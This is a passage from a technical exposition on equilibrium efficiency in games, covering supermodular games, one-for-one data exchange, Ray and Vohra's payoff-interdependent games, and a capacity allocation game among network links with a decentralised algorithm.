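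With positive spillovers, every player likes the largest equilibrium $z$ at least as much as any other equilibrium $y$:

$$u_i(y_i,y_{-i})\ \le\ u_i(y_i,z_{-i})\ \le\ u_i(z_i,z_{-i}).$$

The first inequality holds because the others' actions are at least as high in $z$, and the second because $z_i$ is a best response to $z_{-i}$.

A profile that is not an equilibrium can still dominate $z$. Let two players choose actions between 0 and 3 and receive

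$$u_i=x_i-\tfrac12x_i^2+x_j .$$

Each player's best action is 1 whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has $x_1=x_2=1$ and gives each player $3/2$. If both chose 2, each would get 2. The prisoner's dilemma also fits the definitions, with cooperation as the higher action. Supermodularity with positive spillovers lets us identify the best equilibrium, but players still ignore the benefits their actions bring to others.

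### Swapping data one for one

In one recent model the largest equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal among all profiles. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, consider participants who want data but cannot pay each other for it, such as hospitals that may not sell patient records. Participant $i$ collects $x_i$ samples at a cost of $c_i$ each. Every pair then swaps copies one for one until the participant with fewer samples has no more to offer. Participant $i$ ends up with access to

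$$t_i=x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\min(x_i,x_j)$$

samples and has the payoff $b_i(t_i)-c_ix_i$. The benefit function $b_i$ is continuous and concave and never decreases, and the benefit of an extra sample tends to zero as the total grows.

Hakim and colleagues prove that this game is supermodular, with positive spillovers, when they describe each profile by the totals $t_i$. It is not supermodular in the amounts collected, because a participant who wants ten samples will collect all ten if its only partner collects none, but just five if the partner collects five. Let $k$ be the number of participants who collect more than $i$ does, plus one for $i$ itself. If $i$ collects one more sample, it gains access to $k$ more, so each additional accessible sample costs it $c_i/k$. When the others' totals rise, more of them are above $i$, and this cost falls.

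Their algorithm for the largest equilibrium uses the numbers $s_i^k$, where $s_i^k$ is the largest total at which participant $i$ would still pay $c_i/k$ for another sample. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set $k=n$. Find the participant with the smallest $s_i^n$ and fix its total at that level.
2. Reduce $k$ by one. Among the remaining participants, find the one with the smallest $s_i^k$. Fix its total at that level, or at the previous participant's total if that is higher.
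3. Repeat the second step until every total is fixed, then work out the amounts collected from the totals.

The running time grows with the square of the number of participants.

For example, let two participants have a cost of 1 per sample and benefits $b_1(t)=2\sqrt t$ and $b_2(t)=6\sqrt t$. With $k=2$, the thresholds are 4 and 36, so the algorithm fixes participant 1's total at 4. With $k=1$, participant 2's threshold is 9. These totals require participant 1 to collect two samples and participant 2 to collect seven. Their payoffs are 2 and 11, compared with 1 and 9 if each worked alone.

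No profile dominates this one. Participant 1 can never have access to more than $2x_1$ samples, so its payoff is at most $2\sqrt{2x_1}-x_1$, which has its maximum of 2 at $x_1=2$. This profile already gives participant 1 that payoff. When participant 1 collects two samples, participant 2 cannot get more than 11. This is the method of satisfying the players one after another from the first section.

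The general proof starts from the assumption that some other profile dominates the computed equilibrium. If nobody collects more than in equilibrium, nobody can be better off, because each participant receives no more from the others and was already making its best choice. So somebody must collect more, and the proof looks at the first such participant in the order in which the algorithm fixed them. Earlier participants collect no more than in equilibrium, so each extra sample gives this participant access to at most $k$ more, where $k$ is the value at its own step. The algorithm fixed its total at a level beyond which even $k$ more samples are not worth the cost of collecting one. This participant is therefore worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

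Besides the conditions on costs and benefits, the theorem assumes that samples are interchangeable and do not overlap. Hakim and colleagues extend it to cases where only some pairs may swap or where participants must collect whole numbers of samples. In both extensions, the game need not be supermodular and may have no equilibrium that everyone prefers to the others, but modified algorithms still find a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium. This suggests the efficiency comes from one-for-one exchange rather than supermodularity.

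Other equilibria of the same game can be inefficient. Suppose two participants each value a sample at 0.75, up to a total of ten, and collecting one costs 1. Neither would collect anything alone, but swapping gives each of them two samples for the cost of collecting one. Both collecting $x$ samples is an equilibrium for any $x$ from 0 to 5, and gives each a payoff of $x/2$. The algorithm selects $x=5$, which Pareto-dominates the others.

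The theorem also compares only profiles under the one-for-one rule. In the example with payoffs of 2 and 11, participant 2 has five samples that participant 1 never sees. If participant 2 gave away copies, participant 1's payoff would rise to 4 without lowering participant 2's. However, if participant 1 expected to receive everything without giving anything in return, it would not collect any samples itself.

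Running the algorithm requires knowing the participants' costs and benefits. If a central body can enforce the amounts it computes, reporting truthfully is an equilibrium. If the body can only recommend amounts, truthful reporting may not be an equilibrium. Suppose one participant wants ten samples, another wants eight, and both value them well above the cost. If both report truthfully, the first collects six and the second collects four. If the first pretends to want none, the second plans to collect eight. The first can then collect five and swap them for five others, getting its ten samples by collecting five instead of six.

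### Players who affect each other only through their payoffs

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, find a class of games in which every equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal, whether the players help or harm each other. A player's payoff depends on their own action and on the other players' payoffs:

$$u_i=f_i(x_i,u_{-i}).$$

The other players' actions matter to player $i$ only through the payoffs they produce. For example, a person may care how happy a friend is but not what makes the friend happy. Similarly, firms' profits may raise national income and so increase demand for one another's goods. In another example, high profits provoke public hostility and lead to penalties on all firms.

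The simplest case has two players and

$$u_1=g_1(x_1)+\beta u_2,\qquad u_2=g_2(x_2)+\beta u_1 ,$$

with $\beta$ strictly between $-1$ and 1. Solving the two equations gives

$$u_1=\frac{g_1(x_1)+\beta g_2(x_2)}{1-\beta^2},\qquad u_1+u_2=\frac{g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)}{1-\beta}.$$

The formula for $u_2$ is the same with the players exchanged. Since $1-\beta^2$ is positive, each player does best by maximising their own $g_i$. Since $1-\beta$ is also positive, these choices maximise the sum of the payoffs, so every equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal. The argument also holds for negative $\beta$.

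Suppose that each player can choose an action with $g_i=3$ or one with $g_i=0$. With $\beta=-1/2$, so that each player dislikes the other's success, the payoffs are:

| | $g_2=3$ | $g_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$g_1=3$** | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |
| **$g_1=0$** | −2, 4 | 0, 0 |

The equilibrium is (2, 2), and either player could get more only at the other's expense. With $\beta=1/2$ the same actions would give each player 6, more than either could get at any other profile. More generally, Ray and Vohra prove that if nobody's payoff falls when another player's payoff rises, one payoff profile dominates all the others and every equilibrium produces it. This rules out a bad equilibrium like the one in the stag hunt.

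The first-order argument against efficient equilibria fails here. At an interior equilibrium, the derivative of $u_j$ with respect to player $j$'s own action is zero. Since player $j$ affects the others only through $u_j$, a small change in that action has no first-order effect on them, so the matrix $A$ of the previous section is zero. But this does not guarantee that the equilibrium is efficient. For example, let $\beta=-2$ and $g_i(x_i)=(x_i-1/2)^2$, with actions between 0 and 1. Solving the equations gives $u_1=(2g_2-g_1)/3$, and symmetrically for $u_2$, so both players choose $1/2$ and get 0. The matrix $A$ is zero at this equilibrium, but both players would get $1/12$ if they both chose 1.

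### The conditions and the proof

Ray and Vohra exclude such cases with three conditions. Here $f(x,u)$ is the list of all the $f_i(x_i,u_{-i})$, and $\|u\|$ is the largest absolute value in $u$.

- **Continuity:** each $f_i$ is continuous in the other players' payoffs.
- **Coherence:** for every action profile $x$, exactly one payoff profile satisfies $u=f(x,u)$. There is also a bound $B(x)$ such that $\|f(x,u)\|<\|u\|$ whenever $\|u\|>B(x)$.
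- **Subcoherence:** if we fix the payoffs of any group of players, the equations for the remaining players are still coherent.

The bound prevents feedback from growing without limit. With $\beta=-2$, if $g_1$ rises by 0.3, player 1's payoff first rises by 0.3, player 2's then falls by 0.6, player 1's rises by another 1.2, and so on. The equations still have a unique solution, but in it player 1's payoff falls by 0.1, so players do best by minimising their own $g_i$.

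Under these conditions each action profile determines a payoff profile, so the model is an ordinary game. They prove that every pure equilibrium of this game is strongly Pareto-optimal, without assuming anything about the shape of the action sets or how payoffs vary with a player's own action. A pure equilibrium also exists if the action sets are compact, each $f_i$ is continuous in all its arguments and the same bound works for all action profiles.

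The proof starts with a player $i$ who considers switching to a new action. The switch is naively profitable if it would raise player $i$'s payoff with everyone else's payoff held fixed. The other payoffs usually change, but the switch is profitable exactly when it is naively profitable. To prove this, let the others react to a guess $v$ about player $i$'s new payoff, and let $\varphi(v)$ be the payoff that player $i$ then gets. The true payoff is the only $v$ for which $\varphi(v)=v$. By the bound, $\varphi(v)$ is above $v$ when $v$ is very low and below it when $v$ is very high. Since $\varphi$ is continuous, $\varphi(v)>v$ exactly when $v$ is less than the true payoff. Now let $v$ be player $i$'s old payoff. The others then keep their old payoffs too, so $\varphi(v)$ is the naive payoff, and it exceeds the old payoff exactly when the true payoff does.

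Next, suppose that $x^*$ is an equilibrium with payoffs $u^*$, and that another profile $\bar x$ with payoffs $\bar u$ dominates it. No switch from $x^*$ is profitable, so none is naively profitable, and $f_i(\bar x_i,u^*_{-i})\le u_i^*$ for every $i$. With two players, a contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. At least one player gains in moving from $u^*$ to $\bar u$. Call this player 2. Then $f_2(\bar x_2,u_1)$ is at most $u_2^*$ when $u_1=u_1^*$, and equals $\bar u_2>u_2^*$ when $u_1=\bar u_1$. So $\bar u_1$ must be greater than $u_1^*$.
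2. By continuity there is a value $\hat u_1$, at least $u_1^*$ and less than $\bar u_1$, at which $f_2(\bar x_2,\hat u_1)=u_2^*$.
3. If the guess about player 1's payoff is $\hat u_1$, then player 1 actually gets $f_1(\bar x_1,u_2^*)$. This is at most $u_1^*$ and so at most $\hat u_1$.
4. For a very low guess, player 1 gets more than the guess. By continuity, some guess at or below $\hat u_1$ is exactly right.

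This gives a second payoff profile for $\bar x$, different from $\bar u$, which coherence rules out.

With more players, the proof is by induction. It assumes the inequalities

$$f(\bar x,\bar u)\ \ge\ \bar u\ >\ u^*\ \ge\ f(\bar x,u^*),$$

where $>$ means at least as large for every player and larger for at least one. By fixing some players' payoffs at their equilibrium levels, Ray and Vohra show that inequalities of the same form would hold in a smaller game. Subcoherence ensures that the smaller game satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Repeating this eventually leaves one player, whose payoff depends only on their own action. The two ends of the chain are then equal, which is impossible.

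### Why the prisoner's dilemma is not an exception

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't seem to be a game of this kind, since the players care about what the other does rather than how well the other fares. But one can write it in the same form. With the payoffs used in the first section, it is

$$u_i=g_i-2u_j,\qquad g_i=6\text{ for cooperating and }3\text{ for defecting}.$$

If player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, for example, the equations are $u_1=6-2u_2$ and $u_2=3-2u_1$, and the solution is $(0,3)$, as in the table. Here again $\beta=-2$, which violates the bound.

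Capping the payoffs restores the bound but leaves mutual cooperation without a unique payoff profile. Suppose each $f_i$ follows its formula, except that it equals 5 whenever the formula gives more than 5 and $-1$ whenever it gives less than $-1$. Then $f_i$ is continuous and bounded, but mutual cooperation can yield $(2,2)$, $(5,-1)$ or $(-1,5)$.

Discontinuous functions can satisfy coherence. Let a defector get $3-2u_j$ if $u_j$ is between $-1$ and 2, and 2 otherwise. Let a cooperator get $6-2u_j$ if $u_j$ is between $-1$ and 3.5, and 3.5 otherwise. Every action profile then has exactly one payoff profile, the one in the original table, but small changes in one player's payoff can make the other's jump. Ray and Vohra give a similar example. Their printed version has a cut-off only for high values of $u_j$, so it violates the bound when $u_j$ is very low. Adding a cut-off for low values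 fixes this.

The theorem implies that any game with a dominated equilibrium must violate at least one of its conditions. Being able to write a game in the form $u_i=f_i(x_i,u_{-i})$ is a weak requirement. A game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs meets it if every change in the others' actions that affects player $i$'s payoff also affects the payoff of at least one other player. The theorem also needs subcoherence. Ray and Vohra construct a continuous, coherent three-player game that is not subcoherent, in which the equilibrium payoffs are about $(0.95, 0.5, 0.26)$ and another action profile gives every player 1.

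### How narrow the class is

Ray and Vohra do not argue that such games are common, and they accept that equilibria of games with external effects are typically inefficient. They defend coherence only in some situations where players affect each other through payoffs alone.

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, weaken the bound for smooth games. If $u_1=g_1+au_2$ and $u_2=g_2+bu_1$, the original bound requires both $a$ and $b$ to be between $-1$ and $1$, but their result requires only $ab<1$. One player can therefore care intensely about the other, as long as the other does not care too strongly in return. They also find that, at an interior equilibrium, a small change in the other players' actions has no first-order effect on a player's best choice. They describe the class of games with this property as non-generic, citing Dubey.

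An equilibrium can also be inefficient if the players' actions must satisfy a joint constraint. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who have fixed shares of a good and cannot trade. Suppose the shares are $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0.2$, with $u_1=\log x_1+0.5u_2$ and $u_2=\log x_2$. Both people would be happier if the first gave some of the good to the second. But neither can change their share alone, because the shares must add up to 1.

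Games with shared resources usually fall outside the class for a more basic reason. A driver's delay depends on how many other cars are on the road, not on how much their drivers enjoy the trip. In the resource game with two users, suppose that user 1 takes $1/3$. User 2 earns $1/12$ by taking either $1/6$ or $1/2$, but user 1 earns $1/6$ in the first case and $1/18$ in the second. User 1's payoff is therefore not a function of its own action and user 2's payoff, so this game doesn't fit Ray and Vohra's form.

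## Links that divide capacity among data flows

Dubey's theorem does not apply to Gąsior and Drwal's capacity allocation game because the payoffs have kinks. Each player is a link in a data network and splits its capacity among the data flows that cross it. In most earlier network-sharing games, the players were users who chose routes or sending rates. Here each flow has a fixed path. Gąsior and Drwal had in mind self-managing networks, in which each router sets the shares on its own outgoing links and different companies may own the routers.

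Link $l$ has capacity $c_l>0$. Let $a_{lr}=1$ if flow $r$ crosses link $l$, and $a_{lr}=0$ if it does not. A strategy for link $l$ is a list of shares $s_{lr}\ge 0$, one for each flow that crosses it, with

$$\sum_r a_{lr}s_{lr}\le c_l .$$

A flow's rate is the smallest share it gets along its path:

$$x_r=\min_{l:\,a_{lr}=1}s_{lr}.$$

Each flow has a utility $u_r(x_r)$ that increases with its rate, and a link's payoff is a weighted sum of the utilities of the flows that cross it:

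$$Q_l=\sum_r a_{lr}\,b_r\,u_r(x_r).$$

The game has two versions. With uniform payoffs, every $b_r$ is 1. With path-length payoffs, $b_r$ is 1 divided by the number of links that flow $r$ crosses, so a flow that crosses ten links adds a tenth of its utility to each link's payoff. The links' payoffs then add up to the flows' total utility.

Gąsior and Drwal use isoelastic utilities:

$$u_r(x)=\begin{cases} w_r\,\dfrac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} & \gamma>0,\ \gamma\ne1,\\[2mm] w_r\log x & \gamma=1,\end{cases}$$

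where $w_r>0$ is the flow's weight. In both cases the marginal utility is $w_rx^{-\gamma}$, and the relative curvature $-x\,u_r''(x)/u_r'(x)$ equals $\gamma$ at every rate. Borst, Walton and Zwart (2012), in *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness*, give a reason for this choice. Suppose we rank the states of a network by the average utility of its flows, and want the ranking to stay the same when we multiply all rates by the same number. Among increasing, strictly concave and differentiable utilities, only isoelastic ones with a common $\gamma$ have this property. If every link doubles its capacity, the allocation that maximises total utility then doubles every rate.

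A higher $\gamma$ gives more priority to slow flows. With equal weights, maximising total utility comes close to maximising total traffic when $\gamma$ is near zero. As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches the max-min fair allocation, in which no flow can get more capacity without reducing the capacity of another flow that already has the same amount or less.

### The kink and the equilibria it allows

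Suppose $m$ is the smallest share a flow gets from the other links on its path. If link $l$ gives the flow a share $s$, the flow's rate is $\min(s,m)$. Increasing $s$ raises the rate until $s$ reaches $m$ and has no effect after that. The slope of the link's payoff in $s$ therefore drops from $b_ru_r'(m)$ to zero at $s=m$.

The payoff is still concave, because the minimum of concave functions is concave. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that a game has a pure equilibrium if its payoffs are continuous and concave and its strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex. Gąsior and Drwal use this theorem to show that an equilibrium exists. The theorem applies directly when $\gamma<1$. When $\gamma\ge1$, a flow with a rate of zero has a utility of $-\infty$, so existence needs a separate argument, such as the potential-function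 argument below.

Rosen's existence theorem does not imply that any equilibrium is efficient. The resource game in which user $i$ earns $x_i(1-X)$ meets the theorem's conditions, but every user could do better than in the game's only equilibrium. Rosen also proved that the equilibrium is unique under a strict form of concavity. Payoffs in the capacity game do not satisfy this condition because they are flat beyond the kink.

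The capacity game has an exact potential function:

$$P=\sum_r b_r\,u_r(x_r).$$

If one link changes its shares, only the rates of the flows that cross it can change, and these flows have the same weights in $P$ as in the link's payoff. The link's payoff and $P$ therefore change by the same amount, so any allocation that maximises $P$ is an equilibrium.

If $P$ were smooth, there would be no other equilibria. *On the Role of a Market Maker in Networked Cournot Competition* (2017) adapts a proof by Neyman that every equilibrium maximises the potential if the potential is concave and continuously differentiable. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, show how a kink can break this result. In their example, two players choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-100$ and $100$, and both receive

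$$5-|x_1+x_2|-0.1\,(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

Both players get the maximum payoff of 5 if they choose zero. But $(4,-4)$ is also an equilibrium, where each gets only 1.8. If player 1 moves slightly towards zero, the squared term raises the payoff by 0.8 per unit, but the absolute value term lowers it by 1 per unit because the choices no longer cancel. The players can improve on $(4,-4)$ only by moving together. The same problem arises when network links share a flow.

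### Two links and three flows

In one example, two links each have capacity 1. A long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries a local flow that crosses no other link. Utilities are logarithmic with equal weights, and payoffs are uniform.

Suppose link 2 gives the long flow a share $m>0$. If link 1 gives it $s$ and the local flow the rest, link 1's payoff is

$$\log\min(s,m)+\log(1-s).$$

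For $s$ above $m$, link 1's payoff falls as $s$ rises, since link 1 takes capacity from its local flow without speeding up the long flow. For $s$ below $m$, the payoff is $\log s+\log(1-s)$, which rises until $s=1/2$. Link 1's best response is therefore to match link 2's share, up to a maximum of $1/2$. The same is true of link 2, so the links are in equilibrium whenever both give the long flow the same share $x$, with $0<x\le 1/2$. If we allow payoffs of $-\infty$, $x=0$ is also an equilibrium, because neither link can raise the long flow's rate alone.

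| Long flow's rate | Each local flow's rate | Each link's payoff | Flows' total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.41 | −2.51 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | −1.50 | −1.91 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1.39 | −2.08 |

In equilibrium, each link's payoff is $\log x+\log(1-x)$, so both links do better at a higher $x$. At $x=1/2$, each link gets its highest payoff over all profiles. This equilibrium therefore dominates all the others and is the only strongly Pareto-optimal profile for the links.

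The kink keeps the other equilibria stable. At $x=1/3$, if one link raises its share for the long flow to 0.4, its payoff falls from $-1.50$ to $-1.61$. If both links do so, each link's payoff rises to $-1.43$. Economists have run experiments with human players on games of this kind, called minimum-effort games, in which the lowest contribution determines what everyone gets.

If we describe each profile by the two shares given to the long flow, the game is also supermodular and has positive spillovers, and its largest equilibrium is $x=1/2$. The algorithm in the next section finds this equilibrium.

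### What is best for the flows

The flows' total utility is

$$\log x+2\log(1-x),$$

which is greatest at $x=1/3$. This is the flow optimum, the rates that maximise the sum of the flows' utilities. It is an equilibrium, but both links get more at $x=1/2$. Each link counts the long flow and its own local flow equally and ignores the local flow on the other link.

If we treat the flows as the parties instead, every equilibrium with $x$ above 0 is strongly Pareto-optimal. Both links are full, so speeding up the long flow slows the local flows, and speeding up a local flow slows the long one. At $x=0.1$, for example, both links could do much better, but no change would help one flow without hurting another. Whether an equilibrium of this game is Pareto-optimal can therefore depend on whether the parties are the links or the flows.

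The gap between the two optima widens with the number of links. *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2000) studies a row of $L$ links with capacity 1, one local flow on each and one long flow across them all. It shows that the long flow gets $1/(L+1)$ when we maximise the sum of the logarithms of the rates, and $1/2$ in the max-min fair allocation. The log-sum allocation is the flow optimum, and the max-min fair allocation is the best for every link under uniform payoffs. With ten links, the long flow gets $1/11$ at the flow optimum and $1/2$ at the links' optimum. Each unit of its rate uses a unit of capacity on each of the ten links, so total traffic is 9.2 at the flow optimum and only 5.5 at the links' optimum.

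The gap also depends on $\gamma$. With two links and equal weights, the long flow's rate at the flow optimum is

$$x=\frac{1}{1+2^{1/\gamma}} .$$

This is $1/5$ for $\gamma=1/2$, $1/3$ for $\gamma=1$ and about 0.41 for $\gamma=2$, and it approaches $1/2$ as $\gamma$ grows. The links' optimum is always $1/2$.

These comparisons assume a fixed set of flows that always have data to send. Massoulié and Roberts also consider users who request documents at random times, with each flow ending when its transfer is complete. They find that max-min fair sharing then performs better in this network than maximising the sum of the logarithms. Choosing the optimal allocation for the current flows at each moment may therefore not be the best policy for users over time.

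### Two ways to weight the flows

Gąsior and Drwal prove that, with uniform payoffs, the flow optimum is an equilibrium in every network. This follows from the potential, which equals the flows' total utility when every $b_r=1$. Their own proof uses the same idea. If a link could gain by changing its shares, the total utility of all flows would rise above its maximum, because the flows that do not cross that link would keep their rates.

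With path-length payoffs, the flows' total utility is instead the sum of the links' payoffs. The flow optimum is therefore strongly Pareto-optimal for the links, by the weighted-sum argument of the first section. But it need no longer maximise the potential, in which the utility of a flow across ten links is divided by ten, and it may not be an equilibrium.

Gąsior and Drwal give an example with ten links of capacity 6. A long flow with utility $10\log x_1$ crosses all of them, and a local flow with utility $2\log x_2$ uses only the first. The flow optimum is $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$. With path-length payoffs, the first link gets

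$$\tfrac{10}{10}\log5+2\log1\approx1.61 .$$

If the link cuts the long flow to 2 and gives the local flow 4, its payoff is $\log2+2\log4\approx3.47$. The payoff of each of the other nine links falls from 1.61 to 0.69, and the flows' total utility falls from 16.1 to 9.7.

To see when this happens, suppose that every link gives each flow exactly its rate. A link cannot then speed up a flow that also crosses other links, but it can slow that flow down and give the capacity to its local flows. Let $\mu_l$ be the marginal utility of the local flows on link $l$. The rates are an equilibrium if every link with local flows uses all its capacity, divides what it gives its local flows so that they have the same marginal utility, and satisfies

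$$b_r\,u_r'(x_r)\ \ge\ \mu_l$$

for every non-local flow $r$ that crosses it. These conditions describe all equilibrium rates, because reducing a larger share to the flow's actual rate changes no payoff and gives no other link a new way to gain.

At the flow optimum, each link has a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the flows' total utility would increase if the link had more capacity. A flow's marginal utility equals the sum of the multipliers along its path. For a local flow, this is the multiplier of its own link. With uniform payoffs, the condition therefore requires the sum of the multipliers along a path to be at least as large as any one of them, which is always true. With path-length payoffs, we divide the sum by the number of links, so the average multiplier must be at least as large as the multiplier of each link on the path that has local flows. In the ten-link example, the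 first link has a multiplier of 2. The others have spare capacity and a multiplier of zero, so the average is only 0.2.

Path-length payoffs do work well in the two-link example, where both links have the same price. Each link's payoff becomes $\tfrac12\log x+\log(1-x)$, which is greatest at the flow optimum, $x=1/3$. The table shows the long flow's rate in both examples. Its entries for the links' Pareto optima are for the case where every link gives the long flow its rate and uses any remaining capacity for its local flow.

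| Example | Payoffs | Equilibria | Strongly Pareto-optimal for the links | Flow optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two links | Uniform | up to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two links | Path-length | up to 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ten links | Uniform | up to 5 | 5 or more | 5 |
| Ten links | Path-length | up to 2 | 2 or more | 5 |

In each row, exactly one equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal for the links. That equilibrium is the flow optimum under path-length payoffs in the first example and under uniform payoffs in the second, so neither payoff rule is always better for the flows. If all flows cross the same number of links, the choice of rule does not matter. The potential and the sum of the links' payoffs are then both proportional to the flows' total utility, so the flow optimum is an equilibrium and is strongly Pareto-optimal for the links.

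### The price of stability and the price of anarchy

Two ratios measure how much welfare is lost in equilibrium. The price of stability divides the highest possible welfare by welfare in the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy divides it by welfare in the worst. Gąsior and Drwal apply both to the welfare of the flows. They assume that $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, since otherwise utilities can be negative, which makes the ratios meaningless.

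With uniform payoffs, the price of stability is 1 because the flow optimum is an equilibrium. However, the links may reach a different equilibrium that gives them higher payoffs. In the two-link network with $\gamma=1/2$ and uniform payoffs, the flow optimum has $x=1/5$. Each link's payoff is 2.68 there and 2.83 at $x=1/2$, the best equilibrium for the links. The flows' total utility is 4.47 at $x=1/5$ and 4.24 at $x=1/2$, so the flows lose about 5% of their welfare if the links coordinate on $x=1/2$.

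With path-length payoffs, the price of stability can exceed 1. The flow optimum is unique because utilities are strictly concave, so if it does not satisfy the price condition, every equilibrium has lower total utility than the optimum.

The price of anarchy can be infinite. Gąsior and Drwal consider networks without local flows, in which every flow crosses at least two links. If all the links on each flow's path give it the same share, no link can speed up a flow by itself, and a link that reduces a share only lowers its own payoff. Every such profile is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the weights $b_r$, including the one in which every link allocates nothing. For $\gamma<1$, the flows' welfare in that equilibrium is zero. This equilibrium is not even weakly Pareto-optimal for the links, since all of them would gain if every flow had a positive rate.

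Adding a local flow to each link ensures that the links use their capacity, but they may still give nothing to the flows they share. Gąsior and Drwal study this in a serial network, a row of $L$ links with equal capacity, one local flow on each and one long flow across them all. Let $\chi$ be the long flow's weight divided by the total weight of the local flows. The equilibria range from one in which the long flow gets nothing to one in which it gets the most that every link is willing to give. The flows' welfare is a concave function of the long flow's rate, so the worst equilibrium must be at one end of this range. If it is the one in which the long flow gets nothing, the price of anarchy is

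$$\big(1+\chi^{1/\gamma}\big)^{\gamma}.$$

This grows without limit as the long flow becomes more important. When $\gamma=1/2$ and the long flow has ten times the combined weight of the local flows, it is about 10. Gąsior and Drwal also show that the price of anarchy approaches 1 as $\chi$ approaches zero, which holds if the number of links stays fixed.

For $\chi=1$, they prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 with uniform payoffs, and conclude that it grows to infinity with the number of links when payoffs depend on path length. That conclusion is wrong, because only their upper bound grows. When $\chi=1$, welfare is proportional to $x^{1-\gamma}+(c-x)^{1-\gamma}$, where $c$ is the capacity of each link. This is lowest when $x$ is 0 or $c$, so no equilibrium has lower welfare than the one in which the long flow gets nothing. The price of anarchy is therefore exactly $2^\gamma$ in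 both versions of the game, for any number of links.

When the long flow has less weight than the local flows together, the worst equilibrium can be the one that gives the long flow its largest share. With ten links, equal weights, uniform payoffs and $\gamma=1/2$, the flows' welfare is only 0.5% below its maximum when the long flow gets nothing. It is 23% below when the long flow gets half of every link, although every link then gets its highest possible payoff.

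## A decentralised algorithm for the capacity game

The capacity game can have many equilibria, and in some of them the links leave most of their capacity unused. Gąsior and Drwal give an algorithm that leads the links to a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium without a central planner. Each link repeatedly divides its capacity, using what it can observe about the flows that cross it.

### The one-step rule

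The simplest rule is for each link to divide its capacity as if no other link would slow its flows down. Link $l$ then maximises $\sum_r a_{lr}b_ru_r(s_{lr})$. At the best split, an extra unit of capacity is worth the same to the link whichever flow gets it. This marginal value is $b_rw_rs_{lr}^{-\gamma}$, so the shares are proportional to $v_r=(b_rw_r)^{1/\gamma}$:

$$s_{lr}=c_l\,\frac{v_r}{\sum_j a_{lj}v_j}.$$

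A link can calculate these shares without communicating with the others, but the result need not be an equilibrium. In Gąsior and Drwal's example, link 1 has capacity 10 and link 2 has capacity 100. One flow crosses both links, and each link also has a local flow. Utilities are logarithmic with equal weights and payoffs are uniform, so each link splits its capacity equally between its two flows. Link 1 offers 5 to each, and link 2 offers 50 to each.

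The shared flow can use only 5 of the 50 units that link 2 offers it, so 45 units go unused. If link 2 gave 5 units to the shared flow and 95 to its local flow, its payoff would rise from $\log5+\log50\approx5.52$ to $\log5+\log95\approx6.16$.

### The iterated algorithm

The iterated algorithm reuses this wasted capacity. At the start, no flow is frozen.

1. Every link sets aside the capacity that its frozen flows use and splits the rest among its other flows in proportion to $v_r$.
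2. Every source raises its rate until it reaches the smallest share on its flow's path.
3. A link whose flows now use all its capacity freezes them at their current rates. The other links on their paths cut their shares for these flows to the same rates.
4. The links repeat these steps until every flow is frozen.

In the example, the first round gives rates of 5 for the shared flow, 5 for the local flow on link 1 and 50 for the local flow on link 2. Link 1 is full, so it freezes its two flows. In the second round, link 2 sets aside 5 for the shared flow and gives the other 95 to its local flow. The final rates are (5, 5, 95).

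Each round fills at least one more link, so a network with $L$ links needs at most $L$ rounds. The algorithm must pick a newly full link each time. Gąsior and Drwal's printed formula also includes links that filled in earlier rounds, so a program that implements it literally could pick the same link repeatedly.

### What the links must know

Each link needs data on its own capacity and on the weight $v_r$ and current rate of every flow that crosses it. With path-length payoffs, it also needs the number of links each flow crosses. A link can check whether it is full by adding up its flows' rates and comparing the total with its capacity.

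It is harder to tell whether another link has frozen a flow. Gąsior and Drwal suggest that a link can detect this locally when the flow's rate stops rising, but a rate can also stop rising temporarily. Suppose links 1, 2 and 3 have capacities 2, 10 and 100, and all weights are equal. Flow A crosses only link 1, B crosses links 1 and 2, C crosses links 2 and 3, and D crosses only link 3.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Link that fills |
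|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 91 | 3 |

In the first round, C stops at 5 because link 2 offers it only 5, although link 2 has spare capacity. If link 3 treated C as frozen, it would give 95 to D and hold C at 5 even after link 2 raised its offer to 9. This would not be an equilibrium, because with logarithmic utilities link 3 could raise its payoff from 6.16 to 6.71 by giving 9 to C and 91 to D.

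A link that fills must therefore mark its flows as frozen, for instance with a flag in their packets. The links must also synchronise their rounds.

### Some link always fills

The algorithm would get stuck if a round ended with unfrozen flows but no newly full link. To see why this cannot happen, define the level $\rho_l$ of link $l$ as the capacity it has left for its unfrozen flows, divided by their total weight. The link offers $v_r\rho_l$ to each unfrozen flow $r$.

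Suppose no link with unfrozen flows fills. Pick any such link. It has offered all its capacity but some remains unused, so one of its unfrozen flows must be getting less than its offer. Another link on that flow's path must be offering less, which means it has a lower level. This second link isn't full either, so by the same argument it shares a flow with a third link whose level is lower still. There are finitely many links, so the chain must eventually repeat one. That link's level would then have to be lower than itself, which is impossible.

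By the same reasoning, a link fills exactly when no link that shares an unfrozen flow with it has a lower level. Levels also never fall from one round to the next, because a flow that another link freezes uses at most $\rho_l$ per unit of weight on link $l$, which leaves at least $\rho_l$ for each unit of weight still unfrozen.

### The result is an equilibrium

When flow $r$ has rate $x_r$, its marginal value to a link is

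$$b_rw_rx_r^{-\gamma}=\Big(\frac{x_r}{v_r}\Big)^{-\gamma},$$
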